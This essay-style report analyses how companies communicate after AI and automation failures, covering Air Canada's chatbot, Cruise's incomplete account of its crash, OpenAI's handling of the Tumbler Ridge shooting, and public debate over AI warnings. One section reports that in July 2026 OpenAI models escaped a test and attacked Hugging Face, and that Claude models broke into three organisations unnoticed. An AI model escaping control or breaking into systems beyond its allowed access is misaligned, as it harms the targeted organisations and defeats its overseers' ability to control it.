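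Raji Srinivasan's experiments found that people judge a brand less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a person's. In McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan therefore advises companies to publicise that an algorithm was at fault. This is risky advice for a chatbot developer, because Srinivasan's results also show that the leniency disappears when the algorithm has a name or can learn.

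Denying responsibility can also fail in court. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800. Newspapers around the world reported the airline's defense, even though the sum was small.

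### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but still hit her. After the taxi stopped, its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her.

The next day, Cruise employees met regulators and planned to show them a video of the crash instead of describing it. Internet problems seem to have interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Cruise told reporters that the car had braked hard, but left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported these details. It found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward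 the authorities.

| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's motor vehicle department suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise halts driverless operations nationwide |
| November 2023 | Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigns |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives and cuts about 900 jobs, a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay California's utilities regulator $112,500 |
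| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay the federal road safety agency $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and accepts a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits, its leadership and a year of driverless operation must have cost Cruise far more than the penalties did.

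In Coombs's terms, Cruise turned an accident into a preventable crisis by leaving out part of what happened. It's less clear that candour would have saved the business. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits partly because it judged the cars unsafe, and a full account would have revealed that fault sooner. When General Motors closed the business, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. If Cruise had been honest, it might have faced a shorter suspension and still lost to its competitor Waymo.

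### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say that on 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local school.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account because she had described gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that it did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, the company's threshold for contacting the police.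 It is hard to know what a warning would have achieved, because the local police already knew her. They had visited her home over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, but the public learned of the banned account only when newspapers reported it ten days later. On 24 February, Canadian ministers met company representatives in Ottawa and said they were disappointed. Two days later OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to them that staff could now refer a user to the police even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, and that experts in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the banned account under the new rule. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI had not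 noticed until police released her name.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago". If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI might have found this account in time by checking old bans against the new rule. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about the date of the change. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this.

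British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the new rule "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds. Canadians disagreed on the threshold in a March poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), in which 32% wanted to require AI companies to report "potentially illegal" activity and 45% wanted to require this only for illegal activity. Describing a shooting to a chatbot may not be a crime, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report the account under the more popular option.

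Sam Altman apologized on 24 April, 73 days after the shooting and about a month after he promised to. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) printed the whole letter. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Altman wrote, and he promised to work with governments to prevent similar tragedies. He explained that he, Eby and the mayor had agreed the town needed time to grieve. But the day before the letter appeared, the mayor said he did not know when the apology would come.

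Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The letter expressed regret and sympathy but did not explain why OpenAI had stayed silent or offer the families anything. By Coombs's standards this was probably too little, because employees had raised the alarm and many people would therefore consider the failure preventable.

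Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. The province sued later that month, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bereaved families may need money and answers however well a company apologises, so the lawsuits do not prove that the apology failed. They help explain why companies word apologies so carefully. British Columbia's law generally stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, but the victims are suing in California.

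The September lawsuits contain a more damaging allegation, that OpenAI's public relations staff overruled safety employees who wanted to call the police. OpenAI strongly denies it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026) that Chris Lehane, who leads public affairs, had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. Coombs warns against mixing denial with apology, but if the allegation was false, OpenAI had little choice but to deny it. The company could regret not calling the police and still dispute who made the decision. But if evidence in court supports the allegation, the denial will do more damage than silence, as Cruise's omission did.

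### Who disclosed the July 2026 escapes

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI had not yet told the public that its models had escaped from a test, and it revealed days later that they were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

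Anthropic then searched its own records and reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in at least one case as early as April. This looks like the better way to break bad news, because experiments have generally found that revealing its own failure before anyone else does makes a company more credible, an effect researchers call "stealing thunder". But Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it had to admit that the break-ins had gone unnoticed for as long as three months.

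Neither disclosure reassured campaigners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and urged the government to act. By September, Axios described Washington as rattled by the attack. Without before-and-after polls on the two companies, nobody can say whether Anthropic benefited from its disclosure.

### Anthropic's employees agree with Coxon

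Coxon's resignation in September presented Anthropic with what Coombs calls a challenge, an accusation that a company is behaving wrongly. Coombs recommends denying a challenge when possible, but Anthropic could hardly do so because its chief executive had been giving similar warnings for years.

The best-known replies came from individual employees. Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger, and Marks stressed that his views were personal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks said companies keep building a technology their own staff fear because of commercial pressure and concern about less responsible competitors. Marks added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

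These replies were unusually frank, but they didn't say what the company would do differently, which is the part of Coombs's advice meant to reassure people. An individual researcher can't announce that on a company's behalf. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It would have to disclose serious risks to investors, so publicly denying a danger that might later appear in its prospectus would have been reckless.

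### Marketing, hypocrisy or candour

Axios describes a dilemma AI companies face when they talk about the future. Many people think of today's AI as the chatbot that tidies up their emails, so they don't see why companies say it will transform their lives. But when companies say that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

Critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing can cite a financial motive. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that the industry deliberately made itself look menacing because it expected financial markets to reward it. Fear may also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. In a July opinion article, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised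 people who treat AI's dangers as a reason for "an extreme concentration of power", according to the Center for AI Safety. Meta competes with the companies that give the warnings, so Zuckerberg also has an interest in making this argument.

The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why people worried before there was much to sell. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. Krugman himself thinks the menacing image made the industry very unpopular. The warnings could still be insincere, because a strategy can please investors and put off everybody else.

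The charge of hypocrisy is more serious, and it gets stronger if the warnings are sincere. Someone who believes a technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, seems to have an overwhelming reason not to build it. Companies usually respond that less careful companies would build it anyway. This could be true, but every company building the technology can use the same argument. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped its staff justify pressing ahead.

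Defenders of the warnings have a good answer to both charges. The public needs the information whatever the motive, and a hypocrite can still be right about a danger. Employees see new models weeks before release and early training results months before. If they kept quiet to avoid looking like hypocrites, voters and governments would learn about a danger later.

A warning by itself is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company might issue one too. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of sincere companies would warn the public and 60% of cynical ones would. If a company was equally likely to be either before it gave a warning, the chance that it is sincere rises only to 80 ÷ (80 + 60), or 57%. Coxon's resignation two months before his shares vested is stronger evidence. If 10% of sincere employees would do that and only 1% of cynical ones, the same calculation gives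 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%. An act that requires a sacrifice is generally more convincing than words, though a sincere person can still be mistaken about the danger.

By that standard, the companies' record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the July escapes, which presumably delayed them. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

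### Trying to change the public's mind

Some people in the industry would prefer fewer warnings. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist at OpenAI, complained that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible", according to Fortune (2026). A recent NBC News poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Lehane's team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, and OpenAI's president has helped fund election campaigns.

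OpenAI did not keep to a calmer message for long. By early September, Altman was warning of a frightening phase in AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing toward AI that builds better versions of itself was risky and that he favoured binding rules to slow the whole industry. Pachocki may well have been right, but a public affairs team can't easily persuade outsiders to tone down their language while the company's chief scientist is publishing such warnings.

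Public relations can itself become a grievance. OpenAI denies the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' allegation, and no court has tested it, but it is powerful because it fits a common suspicion that companies care more about their image than about who gets hurt. The involvement of a well-known strategist makes that suspicion easier to believe.

No one has published a measurement of whether OpenAI's efforts changed anyone's opinion. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm barely moved between March and September, and opposition to local data centres rose. That rules out a large improvement in public opinion, but opinion might have been even worse without the public relations work.

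To find out, a company could run advertisements in randomly chosen cities and compare opinion there with opinion elsewhere. Political scientists did something similar in Texas in 2006, when they randomly varied the timing and amount of Governor Rick Perry's television advertising. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but that most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Attitudes to AI may change differently, since people have less settled views of AI companies than of a sitting governor. But if the effect fades as quickly, a company would have to keep advertising to keep what it had gained.
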